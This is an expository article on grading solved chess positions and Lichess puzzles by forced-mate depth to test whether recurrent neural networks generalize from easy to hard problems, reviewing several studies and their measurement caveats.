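# Solved game positions graded by depth as tests of easy-to-hard generalization in neural networks

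## Forced wins, solved positions and easy-to-hard experiments

A position in a board game is solved when someone has proved what its outcome will be if both sides play as well as possible. In chess the proof often also gives the length of the win, for example that White needs exactly seven moves against the best defence. Knowing the length makes solved positions useful for testing neural networks, which are computer models that learn a task from examples. An experimenter can train a network on positions with short wins, test it on positions with longer ones, and grade every answer against a label that is equally certain for both. These experiments test easy-to-hard generalization, which is performance on hard problems after training only on easy ones with reliable labels.

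### Mate in n

A ply is one move by one side, so a White move and Black's answer make two plies. A forced win is a position in which one side can win whatever the other side does. A mate in n is a position in which the side to move can force checkmate within n of its own moves, but not within fewer. If White has a mate in 3, White makes three moves and Black makes two, for a total of five plies.

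The definition is recursive. Let W(n) be the set of positions in which the side to move can force checkmate in at most n moves, with W(0) empty. A position belongs to W(n) if the side to move has some move that either

- gives checkmate at once, or
- leaves the opponent at least one legal reply, with every legal reply leading to a position in W(n−1).

The "at least one legal reply" condition excludes stalemate, which is a draw. The depth d of a won position is the smallest n for which the position is in W(n). If the attacker has a mating move, d = 1. Otherwise, the attacker picks the move that minimizes the greatest depth the defender can reach by replying, and d is 1 plus that depth. Positions without a forced mate count as infinitely deep.

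A forced mate is difficult mostly because it must work against every defence by Black, so a single line of play does not prove it. If Black has five legal replies at each turn, someone who already knows White's best moves must still check 5 lines to confirm a mate in 2, 25 for a mate in 3 and 125 for a mate in 4. Someone who doesn't know them must also search through White's alternatives. Depth is therefore a natural measure of how much calculation a position demands, at least for a solver that calculates.

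### Filling a table from checkmate backwards

Retrograde analysis starts from the checkmates and works backwards, so there is no need to search forward from each position separately. *Checkmate With King and Rook*, a beginners' guide on Chess.com, describes how White wins with a king and a rook against a lone king. White aims for a position in which Black's king stands on the edge of the board, the rook attacks it along that edge, and White's king stands directly opposite and takes away the other three escape squares. The table begins with one such position and steps back one ply at a time. Each square is named by its file (a to h) and rank (1 to 8).

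| To move | White king | White rook | Black king | Entry | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | b6 | h8 | b8 | checkmated | The rook gives check and Black has no legal move |
| White | b6 | h1 | b8 | mate in 1 | Rook to h8 gives the row above |
| Black | b6 | h1 | a8 | lost in 1 | The only legal move, king to b8, gives the row above |
| White | c6 | h1 | a8 | mate in 2 | King to b6 gives the row above, and no move mates at once |
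| Black | c6 | h1 | b8 | lost in 2 | King to a8 gives the row above; king to a7 also allows a mate in 2; king to c8 allows a mate in 1 |
| White | d6 | h1 | b8 | mate in 3 | King to c6 gives the row above, and nothing is faster |

The fifth row illustrates the recursion. Black has three legal moves, and the position counts as lost only because all three lose. Its number comes from the moves that delay the loss longest.

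A computer does the same thing with all positions together. Chessprogramming wiki's *Retrograde Analysis* describes the procedure Ken Thompson published in 1986. The program first lists every position in which Black is to move and is checkmated. It takes back every possible White move from each of these, which gives the positions where White has a mate in 1. It then takes back Black moves from those positions to find candidates, in which Black could allow a mate in 1. For each candidate, the program generates all of Black's legal moves and marks the position as lost only if every move leads to a position already known to be won for White. The next pass starts from the positions it kept. The program stops when a pass finds nothing new, and White cannot win any legal position with White to move that it has not reached. Each position is added on the earliest pass that can reach it, so the pass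 number is its exact depth.

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the exact outcome, and usually a distance to it, for every position with a few given pieces. *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play* (Bellman, 1964) outlined how to compute perfect play for most endings with kings and pawns, and the Chessprogramming wiki credits Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 dissertation with the first implementation. Tablebases are feasible because a few pieces can be arranged in relatively few ways, even if many sequences of moves connect those arrangements. They now cover all of the roughly 428 trillion chess positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. A limitation for measuring depth is that the seven-piece tables in common use store the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which can be much shorter than the distance to mate. Complete tables of distance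 to mate are freely available for up to six pieces.

The whole table for king and rook against king is small. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* (1994), a dataset by Michael Bain and Arthur Hoff, holds 28,056 positions, each labelled as a draw or with White's depth of win from zero to sixteen. Its documentation warns that the database "is not guaranteed correct", although the number of positions at each depth agrees with an earlier table. Readers can check such a table because the recursion relates every entry to the entries one ply away.

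### Training on shallow wins, testing on deep ones

When exact depths are known, researchers can train a network only on positions of depth 1 to k, for some chosen k, and test it at depth k+1, k+2 and so on, reporting accuracy separately for each depth. They also hold out some positions of depth 1 to k to measure in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on unseen problems as difficult as the training problems. They then train a second network of the same design on the same number of positions drawn from all depths, and give it the same tests.

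The results on deep positions are hard to interpret without the second network, trained at all depths, for comparison. Suppose k is 3 and the network trained on shallow wins finds the winning move in 40% of mates in 5. If the network trained at all depths finds it in 42%, then mates in 5 are hard for networks of this design, and training only on shallow positions barely lowered accuracy. If it finds it in 90%, most of the skill did not carry over to mates in 5.

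It makes more sense to train the network to output a winning move, or a verdict of won or not won, than the depth of the win. Those answers take the same form at every depth, whereas a network trained to name the depth, and shown only depths 1 to 3, is never trained to answer "5". Training must also exclude the deeper positions, so depth labels alone are not enough. Bain split the king-and-rook table by depth for machine-learning experiments in the 1990s, but according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a learner working on depth d received all the deeper positions as negative examples during training.

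Exact labels from a tablebase let testers grade a network on positions they cannot solve themselves, including ones the best human players have misjudged. *A Memory Efficient Retrograde Algorithm and Its Application To Chinese Chess Endgames* (Wu and Beal, 2002) reports an ending that top players had analysed for years and believed drawn, but which the computed table shows to be a win. Exact labels also prevent experimenters from mistaking label errors for a failure to generalize. Labels from human experts, or from a chess program that searches for a limited time, are likely to be wrong more often as positions get deeper, so accuracy measured against them would fall with depth even for a network that played perfectly.

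Researchers on AI oversight are interested in easy-to-hard experiments because people may be able to reliably label only the easy cases of a task, while the systems they train will also face hard ones. With solved positions, an experimenter can reproduce this situation by withholding the labels for deep positions during training, then use those labels to check whether the network got the deep positions right.

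### Depth, solution length and human rating

Most chess experiments in this literature use puzzles from Lichess, a free, open-source chess server, rather than tablebases, so they inherit other measures of difficulty. Three scales are in use, and they measure different things.

Exact depth is the number of moves to the forced outcome under best play by both sides. It depends on the position and the rules, not on the players' skill.

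Solution length is the number of moves in the answer that a puzzle collection lists. Lichess builds its puzzles by analyzing games with Stockfish, a strong chess program that chooses moves by searching ahead. It keeps positions in which every move of the solution is the only good one, with an exception for mates in 1. When the solution ends in checkmate, its length should match the depth, though this relies on an engine's search rather than an exhaustive table. Many solutions end earlier, for example with the win of a piece. Such a puzzle may be two moves long even though checkmate is thirty moves away or has never been proved.

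Lichess puzzle ratings measure difficulty from human attempts. Each attempt counts as a rated game between the player and the puzzle, so the puzzle gains points when a player fails and loses points when a player solves it. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) introduced a chess dataset graded by these ratings, along with mazes graded by size and binary strings graded by length. Ratings may not track depth closely, which would have to be tested. Of the four sample puzzles that Lichess prints to explain its file format, two have two-move solutions, but one is a mate in 2 rated 1,760 and the other wins material by a discovered attack and is rated 998.

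The supply of puzzles also limits what an experimenter can do with them. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* counts them by type:

| Type of puzzle | Number |
|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 788,962 |
| Mate in 2 | 735,843 |
| Mate in 3 | 179,232 |
| Mate in 4 | 26,250 |
| Mate in 5 or more | 5,648 |

Almost nine in ten of the checkmate puzzles are mates in 1 or 2. There are plenty of shallow puzzles for training and enough at depth 4 for testing, but the deepest category has few puzzles and doesn't separate them by depth. Tablebases have plenty of deep positions, but these contain only a few pieces and look little like the crowded middlegames of most mating puzzles.

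Researchers outside chess also complain about coarse difficulty scales. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes a debate in which Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data did almost as well on hard tests as training on hard data, while Pikus and colleagues found that the hardest examples brought the largest gains and easy ones very little. It objects that such studies often sort problems only into "easy" and "hard", or use fairly simple tasks such as multiplying digits. Exact depth would at least let both sides measure how much harder their hard problems are.

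### What extrapolation in depth would mean

A network that is trained on easy positions and does well on hard ones has generalized to harder items, which is worth knowing whatever the cause. Extrapolation in depth is a stronger claim. It means that the network solves positions deeper than any in its training data by calculating further rather than by recognising surface patterns.

The recursion makes the stronger claim fairly precise. The step from W(3) to W(4) has the same form as the step from W(2) to W(3), so a network that had learned the step and could repeat it enough times could go beyond its training depth. But a network can often find the right move with less computation. In the king-and-rook table above, the winning first move in both the mate in 2 and the mate in 3 brings White's king closer to Black's. A network that had learned only to move the king closer would get both right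 without considering any of Black's replies. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this shortcut from calculation, so the experiment also needs controls.

The same problem arises with language models. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) defines easy-to-hard generalization as applying one procedure at different complexities, for example training on plans of three steps and testing on plans of five. In its experiment, Qwen language models trained on 802 instances at or below a set complexity also improved on harder instances under every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the models generalized to harder items, but it doesn't show whether they carried out more steps or simply got better at this sort of task.

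### Feed-forward and recurrent networks

A network's design determines whether it can repeat a step. A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so it does the same amount of sequential work on a mate in 1 as on a mate in 9. A recurrent, or looped, network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and each pass is an iteration. The recurrent networks in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) have four layers in the block and four outside it, so ten iterations amount to 44 layers of processing. After training, the experimenter can run the same network for fifteen or fifty iterations without adding any weights.

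A deep feed-forward network may have more than enough layers to calculate a mate in 5, but it cannot extend what it learned on shorter problems, because each layer performs its own function and there is no block to run again. A recurrent network can repeat a block, but training must still produce one that is useful to repeat. Training did so for mazes. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on small mazes with 20 iterations, and these networks solved about half of a set of larger mazes. With five more iterations at test time, they solved over 70%. However, solving a maze requires only one open path, whereas a mate in n requires an answer to every reply by the opponent.

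## Recurrent networks trained on easy chess puzzles

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the maze experiment as part of a larger study that also tested recurrent networks on the parity of bit strings and on chess puzzles. They made the strings and mazes harder by making them larger, but a chessboard always has 64 squares, so they ranked the chess puzzles by difficulty using their Lichess ratings.

### The puzzles and the scoring

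The network receives a position as an 8×8×12 array, with one 8×8 grid for each of the six types of piece in each colour. Each grid has a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. In the dataset that Schwarzschild and colleagues published, the first six grids always hold the pieces of the player to move, so the network needs no separate signal for whose turn it is. The researchers left castling rights and en passant (a special pawn capture) out of the array for convenience. The target is a single 8×8 grid with a 1 on the square the piece leaves and on the square it reaches.

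Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested them on 100,000 puzzles rated above that. The network gives every square a score between 0 and 1. The two highest-scoring squares count as its move, and the answer is correct only if both match the target. Two squares picked at random would match about once in 2,000 tries.

The target covers only the first move of the solution, although most Lichess puzzles ask the player for more. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) instead scores the whole line, counting a puzzle as solved only if the model produces every move in the right order. The choice matters for any claim about longer solutions. If a solver finds each move with a probability of 90%, however long the puzzle is, its first-move accuracy is 90% at every length, but its whole-line accuracy falls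 from 81% on two-move puzzles to 66% on four-move puzzles, even though the individual moves are no harder to find.

First-move scoring avoids that built-in decline, but it gives credit even when the network finds the first move without working out what follows. It also fits poorly with the ratings, because a puzzle may be rated highly for a difficult third move that the network never has to find.

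A smaller problem with exact matching is that it marks some correct answers to mate-in-1 puzzles as errors. Lichess accepts any move that gives checkmate, but the dataset lists only one. Mates in 1 are mostly easy puzzles, so this probably lowers measured accuracy more on the easy side of the split.

Later researchers kept much of this setup. OpenAI trained GPT-4-family models on the puzzles, using labels from weaker models. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), a set of benchmarks for language models, includes Lichess puzzles graded by rating.

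### One block of layers, used many times

The networks are convolutional, so each layer computes new values for a square from the current values on that square and its immediate neighbours. The chess networks keep 512 numbers per square. Of the four layers outside the repeated block, one reads in the position and three turn the block's output into scores. The block is residual, so the network adds the output of every two layers to their input, and each pass adjusts the existing values.

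A recurrent network run for T iterations has an effective depth (the number of layers the input passes through) of 4T + 4. For chess, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared networks with effective depths of 84 to 100 layers, or 20 to 24 iterations. The feed-forward networks have the same layers in the same order, but each block has its own weights.

The recurrent and feed-forward networks in this comparison have the same depth but different numbers of weights. A layer with 3×3 filters and 512 channels in and out has about 2.4 million weights, so the recurrent network's shared block of four layers has about 9.4 million. The 20 separate blocks of an 84-layer feed-forward network have about 189 million in total.

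A recurrent network can give an answer after any iteration, so the experimenters need a rule for choosing one. They run the network for a set number of iterations and take the answer from the iteration when it was most confident. This rule doesn't use the correct answer, so it is fair to use on test problems. It also protects against late mistakes, such as in one of their maze examples, where the output is right for two iterations and then a few pixels flip to the wrong value.

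However, the rule makes longer runs harder to interpret. A network that runs for 25 iterations produces five more answers to choose from than one that runs for 20, so some of the gain from running longer could come from the wider choice of answers rather than from further calculation.

### Parity, mazes and chess side by side

In the parity task, the network reads a string of bits x₁, x₂, … and outputs a string of the same length. Each output bit says whether the number of 1s so far is odd:

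yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ (mod 2), with y₀ = 0.

For example, the input 1, 0, 0, 1 gives the output 1, 1, 1, 0. A longer string only requires repeating the same step more times, so parity is about the cleanest possible test of whether a network has learned a repeatable step.

Maze size is an approximate measure of how much work a problem takes. The network must mark exactly the squares on the path from start to finish. The generator places the two endpoints at random, so path lengths vary a lot within each size, and some large mazes have solutions no longer than those of small ones.

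| | Parity | Mazes | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 32 bits | 9×9 | rated below 1,385 |
| Harder test problems | 40 and 44 bits | 13×13 | rated above 1,385 |
| Accuracy on unseen easy problems | above 99% | above 97% | 92% recurrent, 84% feed-forward |
| Recurrent network on harder problems, no extra iterations | 25–35% (40 bits) | about 50% | shown only as a graph |
| Same, with extra iterations | above 90% | above 70% | modest gain |

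Schwarzschild and colleagues plot accuracy on the harder chess puzzles but don't give the numbers, and they describe the gains as "modest in comparison to the other two problem settings". They also tested four bands of 50,000 puzzles each from further up the rating list. Three together cover the 800,000th puzzle to the 950,000th. The caption lists the fourth as 100,000 to 150,000, which would fall inside the training set and is presumably a typo for 1,000,000 to 1,050,000.

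Chess also lacks a control that the other two tasks have. The researchers trained separate networks on the harder strings and the larger mazes, and both kinds of network then solved nearly all unseen problems of that size. They report no such figure for chess, so a low score on puzzles above 1,385 need not mean that the skill failed to carry over.

### Sharing weights and running longer

The study supports two easily confused claims. The first is that a recurrent network does better than a feed-forward network of the same depth. The second is that a recurrent network does better on hard problems when it runs for more iterations than it did in training. Only the second claim is closely related to extrapolation in depth.

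Weight sharing helped in all three tasks. At an effective depth of 44 layers, recurrent networks solved 31% of the 40-bit strings against 25% for feed-forward networks, and 30% of the large mazes against 23%. The difference on mazes was larger with more widely spaced filters, which let each layer draw on more distant parts of the maze. With these filters, recurrent networks solved 51% at 36 layers and feed-forward networks solved 27%.

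In chess, though, the recurrent networks were already eight percentage points ahead on easy puzzles, which test ordinary in-distribution accuracy. With a twentieth of the weights, they have less capacity to memorize their training puzzles, which may force them to learn something more general. The gap is wider on the harder puzzles, but the same advantage could widen it even if the networks did no extra calculation.

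For parity, there is very good evidence that running longer helps. With extra iterations, the recurrent networks went from solving about a third of the longer strings to solving more than 90%. Extra layers did not produce the same improvement in feed-forward networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers, and the best results were 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings.

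Longer strings also took more iterations. Networks trained on 44-bit strings with 10 iterations solved every 16-bit test string in 4 iterations. The researchers plotted the output after each iteration and found that the early bits settled first and the later ones followed in order, much as they would for a person working along the string.

The chess outputs are harder to read. In the example the researchers describe, all squares score equally after the first iteration, and little changes until about the fifteenth. By then the scores favour several moves by one rook, along with a queen check. Over the following iterations they settle on the rook, and then on its destination. The network seems to be narrowing down candidate moves, which it could do with or without calculating the opponent's replies. The output grid has room for only one move, so it couldn't show those replies even if the network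 had computed them.

Chess does have one advantage over parity as a test. In parity, information moves only one place along the string per layer, so a longer string needs more layers just to carry the first bit to the end. On a chessboard, seven layers are enough to carry information between any two squares, and the block provides that many in two iterations. If a network trained with 20 iterations improves with 25, it can't be because information needed the extra iterations to cross the board.

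The study breaks its results down only by rating, so it does not show whether the gains are concentrated in puzzles with longer solutions, as they should be if the extra iterations were extending a calculation. The researchers report that extra iterations did not help on easy parity and maze problems, but they do not report this check for chess. Later versions of the design, which feed the puzzle back in at every iteration, can run for much longer, but their accuracy on chess still levels off.

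### What a puzzle rating measures

Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves raise the main doubt about the chess results. They assume that higher-rated puzzles need more computation, but they accept that ratings "may be weak surrogates for algorithmic complexity". Research on Lichess ratings now gives some indication of how weak they are as surrogates.

Lichess sets its ratings with a system called Glicko-2, a refinement of the older Elo system. Under the Elo formula, a player rated r solves a puzzle rated R with probability

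p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R − r)/400)).

A player rated 1,385 should solve half of the puzzles at that rating and about one in eleven of those rated 1,785. The formula doesn't use the position or the length of the solution. Lichess awards fewer points for a puzzle that the player chose by theme, such as forks (one piece attacking two others), because, according to Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!*, the theme is a significant hint. The hint makes the puzzle easier for a person without changing its depth.

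Puzzle ratings rise with solution length on average. *Deep Analysis of Lichess Puzzles*, a Lichess user's school project covering about 5.5 million puzzles, found that mates in 1 are quite easy and long puzzles are harder. Ratings also reflect more than human weaknesses, since *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that they correlate significantly with how often language models solve the puzzles.

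Solution length leaves much of the variation in puzzle ratings unexplained. Miłosz and Kapusta (2024), in *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers*, trained a network on about 4.2 million Lichess puzzles. They gave it the positions along the solution and the correct moves, so it could in effect count the moves in all but the longest puzzles. Its best version missed the rating by 218 points on average. Always guessing the mean would miss by roughly 430 points if ratings follow a bell curve, so the network had learned a good deal. But uncertainty in the ratings themselves would account for an average miss of only about 70 points. If ratings depended mainly on length, the network should have come much closer.

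Puzzle ratings seem to depend partly on how natural the right move looks to a person. Woodruff, Imbing and Cognetta (2025), in *The bread emoji Team's Submission*, compared two kinds of chess network as a basis for predicting ratings. Maia networks imitate human players of a given strength, while Leela networks train by self-play to be as strong as possible. In the team's earlier system, features from a Maia network imitating players rated 1,300 gave a typical error of about 238 points, against about 256 for the Leela networks. The difference is not large, but it favours the weaker network, the opposite of what one would expect if ratings mostly measured how much calculation a position demands.

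The winning entry in the same 2025 competition, described in Björkqvist's *Estimating the Difficulty of Chess Puzzles* (2025), also relied heavily on imitation of human play. It combined an adapted version of a newer Maia network with dozens of other inputs. One was the number of moves in the solution. Others included the probability that various chess networks assign to each correct move, the number of checks and captures available, whether the solution accepts a sacrifice, and how much searching Stockfish needs to find the move.

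The ratings are also imprecise close to the cut. In the data that Miłosz and Kapusta used, most puzzles have a rating deviation (Glicko-2's measure of uncertainty) between 80 and 90 points, so a puzzle listed at 1,450 could easily belong below 1,385. New puzzles start at 1,500, and Björkqvist notes that many puzzles are rated near that value, some of which may have had few attempts. The bands further up the list are less affected.

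### A long mate that looks easy and a short one that does not

Two positions with few pieces show how poorly depth can match apparent difficulty. White moves first in both. The second is a composed problem usually credited to Paul Morphy, the leading player of the 1850s.

| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| White | king h3, rook a1 | king c8, rook a1, pawn b6 |
| Black | king h8, queen d2, rooks b2 and c2, pawns g7 and h7 | king a8, bishop b8, pawns a7 and b7 |
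| Depth | mate in 4 | mate in 2 |
| Winning first move | rook to a8, check | rook to a6 |
| Black's legal replies | 3 | 7 |

In the first position, Black's king is shut in behind its own pawns. White's only check is rook to a8, which Black can answer only by blocking. The longest defence is rook to b8, then the other rook to c8, then queen to d8. White captures each piece with check, and the last capture is mate on the fourth move. No other first move is faster, because any other would give Black time to advance a pawn and open an escape square. Yet most players would choose rook to a8 at once, without calculating, because it is the standard way to attack a king trapped on its back row.

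The second position is half as deep. White's winning move is rook to a6, which gives no check, captures nothing and lets a pawn take the rook. If Black takes it, White's pawn advances to b7 and gives mate. If Black plays any of the six available bishop moves instead, the rook takes the pawn on a7 and gives mate. The rook has to go to a6 because there it stops Black's a-pawn from advancing. The obvious check, rook takes a7, loses the rook to the bishop.

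A network that had only learned to check a trapped king would solve the mate in 4 but not the mate in 2. If these were Lichess puzzles, the mate in 4 would probably have the lower rating, so a split by rating could put it in the training set and the mate in 2 in the test set. The network would then have trained on a deeper mate than the one in the test set, so solving the test puzzle, though impressive, would not show extrapolation to greater depth.

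### Splitting the same puzzles by depth

The 2021 experiment could have graded some of its puzzles by depth instead of rating. Each row of Lichess's published database contains the full solution, and checkmate puzzles also have a tag such as "mateIn2". The sample mate in 2 rated 1,760 is hard under the 2021 rule, but a split by depth could put it with the easy puzzles.

An experimenter could train on mates in 1 and 2, then test separately on mates in 3, in 4, and in 5 or more. Counting the moves in the listed solutions would separate the last group by depth. Using only checkmates would exclude most of the data, since according to Lichess only about two million of its more than six million puzzles end in mate. Every puzzle has a solution length, with about half needing two moves and about one in twelve needing four or more, but this length matches depth only for the mates.

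The two labels also allow depth and rating to be tested against each other, by comparing mates in 3 rated below 1,385, which are deep but easy for people, with mates in 2 rated well above 1,385, which are shallow but hard. If a recurrent network trained on easy mates in 1 and 2 needed extra iterations mainly for the easy mates in 3, that would suggest it uses them to calculate further ahead. If it needed them mainly for the hard mates in 2, the extra iterations would be helping with whatever makes a move hard to spot.

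## Later recurrent networks and their accuracy ceiling on chess

Splitting the puzzles by depth would reveal little about networks that cannot use extra iterations, and the 2021 networks could use only a few. When they run for much longer than in training, they lose answers they had already found. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. Their team, which included most of the researchers from the 2021 study, changed both the network and its training to prevent it. The new networks solved string and maze problems many times larger than before. On chess they became stable, but running them longer hardly improved their accuracy.

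### Why long runs go wrong

Bansal and colleagues first retrained the older design with 30 iterations, more than in 2021, to make the comparison fairer. After training on 9×9 mazes, its accuracy on 13×13 mazes peaked at 86% at around 40 iterations, then collapsed with further iterations. On chess, its accuracy held up until about 70 iterations, then fell sharply.

The older design has two weaknesses that could cause this. The network receives the puzzle only at the start, then works only from its own intermediate values. If an iteration slightly distorts those values, the network can't correct them against the original puzzle, and the next iteration builds on the error. Training also checks the answer only after the last iteration, so a network can do well in training by reaching the answer at iteration 30, even if it can't keep it at iteration 31.

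Overthinking affects recurrent transformers as well as these small convolutional networks. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found that too many iterations also lower the transformers' accuracy.

### Recall

The first remedy, recall, feeds the original problem back into the repeated block at every iteration. If x is the puzzle and φᵢ stands for the network's intermediate values after i iterations, a run of m iterations is

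φ₀ = p(x)

φᵢ = r([φᵢ₋₁, x]) for i = 1, …, m

answer = h(φₘ).

Here p is the layer that reads in the puzzle, r is the repeated block, and h is the set of layers that turns the final values into an answer. The square brackets mean that the network stacks the puzzle on top of its current values. Without recall, the middle line would be φᵢ = r(φᵢ₋₁). In chess, the 12 grids that describe the position append 12 numbers to the 512 for each square, and an extra layer reduces these 524 numbers to 512. Each iteration therefore has five layers instead of four.

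Bansal and colleagues tested whether networks with recall rely on the input puzzle as they work. They ran a network for 50 iterations on one maze, then replaced its intermediate values with those from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved the original maze 97% of the time, while networks without recall never did. The researchers ran similar tests on bit strings, but not on chess.

### Progressive loss

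The second remedy changes the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Progressive loss rewards the network for improving a partial answer, whatever iteration that answer came from. Each training step works as follows, with m as the maximum number of iterations:

1. Choose n at random from 0 to m−1, then choose k at random from 1 to m−n.
2. Run the network for n iterations without tracking gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights.
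3. Run it for k more iterations with gradients, and measure the error of the answer. This is L_progressive.
4. Run the network again from the start for all m iterations, and measure the error of that answer. This is L_full.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce L = (1−α)·L_full + α·L_progressive.

Suppose m is 30, n is 12 and k is 7. The network starts from its state after 12 iterations, and training adjusts only how it uses the next seven. On the next training step, n might be 3 or 25. The network therefore has to learn an update that is useful at any stage, rather than one that works only at a particular iteration.

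The weight α ranges from 0, which is ordinary training, to 1, where only the progressive part counts. Bansal and colleagues used 1 for strings, 0.01 for mazes and 0.5 for chess. They chose these values with a coarse search, which for chess covered only 0, 0.5 and 1. The random starting point seems to matter. When they fixed n at 0 for strings, average accuracy on the longest strings fell from 97% to 90%, although results varied considerably between runs.

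### What the remedies gained on chess

Bansal and colleagues reused the 2021 training set of the 600,000 lowest-rated puzzles and tested the networks on the next 100,000 in order of difficulty. The table gives each network's highest accuracy on those 100,000 puzzles and the iteration at which it occurred.

| Network | Unseen easy puzzles | Puzzles 600,000–700,000 | Best iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
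| Feed-forward | 83.2% | 61.2% | fixed depth |
| Recurrent, neither remedy | 92.9% | 78.8% | 32 |
| Recurrent, progressive loss only | 94.2% | 82.3% | 43 |
| Recurrent, recall only | 94.2% | 82.1% | 29 |
| Recurrent, both remedies | 94.2% | 82.7% | 57 |

Either remedy alone raises accuracy on the harder puzzles by more than three points, and using both adds about another half point. Combining them mainly improves stability, since only the network with both keeps its accuracy when it runs for many iterations.

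The extra iterations improved accuracy very little. The network with both remedies did best at 57 iterations, nearly twice the 30 it had in training. The network with recall alone did best at 29, one fewer than in training, and was only 0.57 percentage points less accurate. The first network therefore solved 570 more puzzles out of 100,000 with almost twice the computation. Some of that gain may be due to the different training, and the difference is within the variation between runs. Comparing the same network at 30 and 57 iterations would better measure the effect of extra iterations, but the researchers show that only as a curve. If the curve is nearly flat, its highest point could fall at 57 largely by chance.

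The averages also leave out about half of the chess networks, which Bansal and colleagues excluded as unconverged because they never reached 99% accuracy on their training puzzles. They applied this rule without looking at test results, so it doesn't directly favour networks that generalize well. However, the feed-forward networks average 96.9% on their training puzzles, so that average must include some networks below the cutoff. This makes the comparison with recurrent networks slightly uneven.

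Whether recurrent networks generalize better than feed-forward networks from easy puzzles to harder ones depends on the measure. Accuracy falls by 11.5 percentage points for the recurrent networks with both remedies, compared with 22 for the feed-forward networks. But the recurrent networks' error rate triples, from 5.8% to 17.3%, while the feed-forward networks' error rate rises by a factor of 2.3.

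It's also unclear how much of the 11.5-point drop is due to the training cutoff. The 94% figure averages over all the easy puzzles, while the test puzzles sit just above the cutoff, and accuracy probably declines with rating inside the training range too. A separate figure for unseen puzzles ranked 500,000 to 600,000 would help. If the networks solved only 85% of those, the cutoff would explain very little of the drop.

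### The same remedies on strings and mazes

The same two remedies had a far larger effect on the other tasks. Networks with both remedies, trained on 32-bit strings with 30 iterations, solved 97% of 512-bit strings, reaching their best accuracy at 237 iterations. After training on 9×9 mazes, they solved 97% of 59×59 mazes at 984 iterations. Feed-forward networks and recurrent networks with neither remedy solved none of these larger problems.

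Bansal and colleagues then tested the network on 100 mazes of size 201×201, and it solved 74. In 20 of the 26 failures, it got a single pixel wrong out of 166,464. In another example, a network solved an 801×801 maze with 20,000 iterations, about 100,000 layers of processing.

Long strings require the extra iterations. Information moves one place per layer, and each iteration has five layers, so the first bit of a 512-bit string needs at least 102 iterations to affect the last one. A network that stopped at 30 could compute the later bits correctly only by luck. On chess, stopping at about 30 lowers accuracy by around half a point.

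Accuracy on chess was no more responsive on harder puzzles. Bansal and colleagues tested the networks on puzzles ranked 700,000 to 800,000 and 1,000,000 to 1,100,000 by difficulty. Both remedies still helped, but they noticed "an apparent ceiling on generalizing from the easy puzzles to much harder ones" and left its cause for future work.

### A network designed to settle

One possible cause was that the networks were still not stable enough. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare, 2024) reported that networks with recall often failed in training, or produced numbers that grew with each iteration until the computer could no longer represent them. Bear and colleagues redesigned the repeated block to be a contraction, a function that brings any two inputs closer together.

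For a fixed puzzle, let g be the function that one iteration applies to the network's intermediate values. It is a contraction if there is a constant K below 1 such that, for any two sets of values a and b,

‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ K · ‖a − b‖,

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them. After m iterations, two runs that started a distance D apart are at most KᵐD apart. If K is 0.9, 50 iterations shrink the gap to about 0.5% of its original size. The changes within a single run shrink in the same way, because each iteration moves the values at most K times as far as the one before. The run therefore settles at a fixed point, a set of values that further iterations leave unchanged. There can be only one such point. If there were two, the function would have to leave both where they are and also bring them closer together.

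This design depends on recall. With recall, each puzzle gives a different function g and so can have its own fixed point. Without it, g is the same for every puzzle, and if g were a contraction, every puzzle would lead to the same answer. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, shows that even when g is not a contraction, networks without recall can generally settle only into a limited set of fixed points that doesn't depend on the puzzle. He suggests that these networks can partly transfer what they learn about choosing among the points when the input keeps its size, as in chess, but not when strings grow from 32 to 512 bits. That would fit the 2022 results, where recall was essential for long strings but made only a modest difference on chess.

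To make the block a contraction, Bear and colleagues had to limit how much each part of it could stretch the distance between two inputs:

- **Convolutional layers.** They divided each layer's weights by their spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input. The layer that feeds in the puzzle needs no limit, because it adds the same amount to both runs and so doesn't affect the distance between them.
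- **Activation functions.** These are the simple curves that a network applies to its values between layers. The researchers allowed only those whose slope never exceeds 1.
- **Residual connections.** The older block adds the output of its layers, B(φ), to their input φ. If the layers have a constant of 0.9, the sum can stretch distances by up to 1.9. Bear and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average, (1−γ)φ + γB(φ), where the network learns γ. With γ at 0.5 throughout, the limit falls to 0.95.

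They kept K close to 1 because a network that settled too quickly would stop before receiving information from distant parts of the problem.

Bear and colleagues describe the limit on K as approximate. The usual way to compute a convolutional layer's spectral norm treats its filter as a flat table of weights, which can understate how much the layer stretches its input. For example, a 3×3 filter with all nine weights equal to 1/3 has a spectral norm of 1 by this method, yet it triples the values in the middle of a uniform board. In practice the constraints seem to have been enough, since Bear and colleagues report in their conference slides that they measured no runaway growth.

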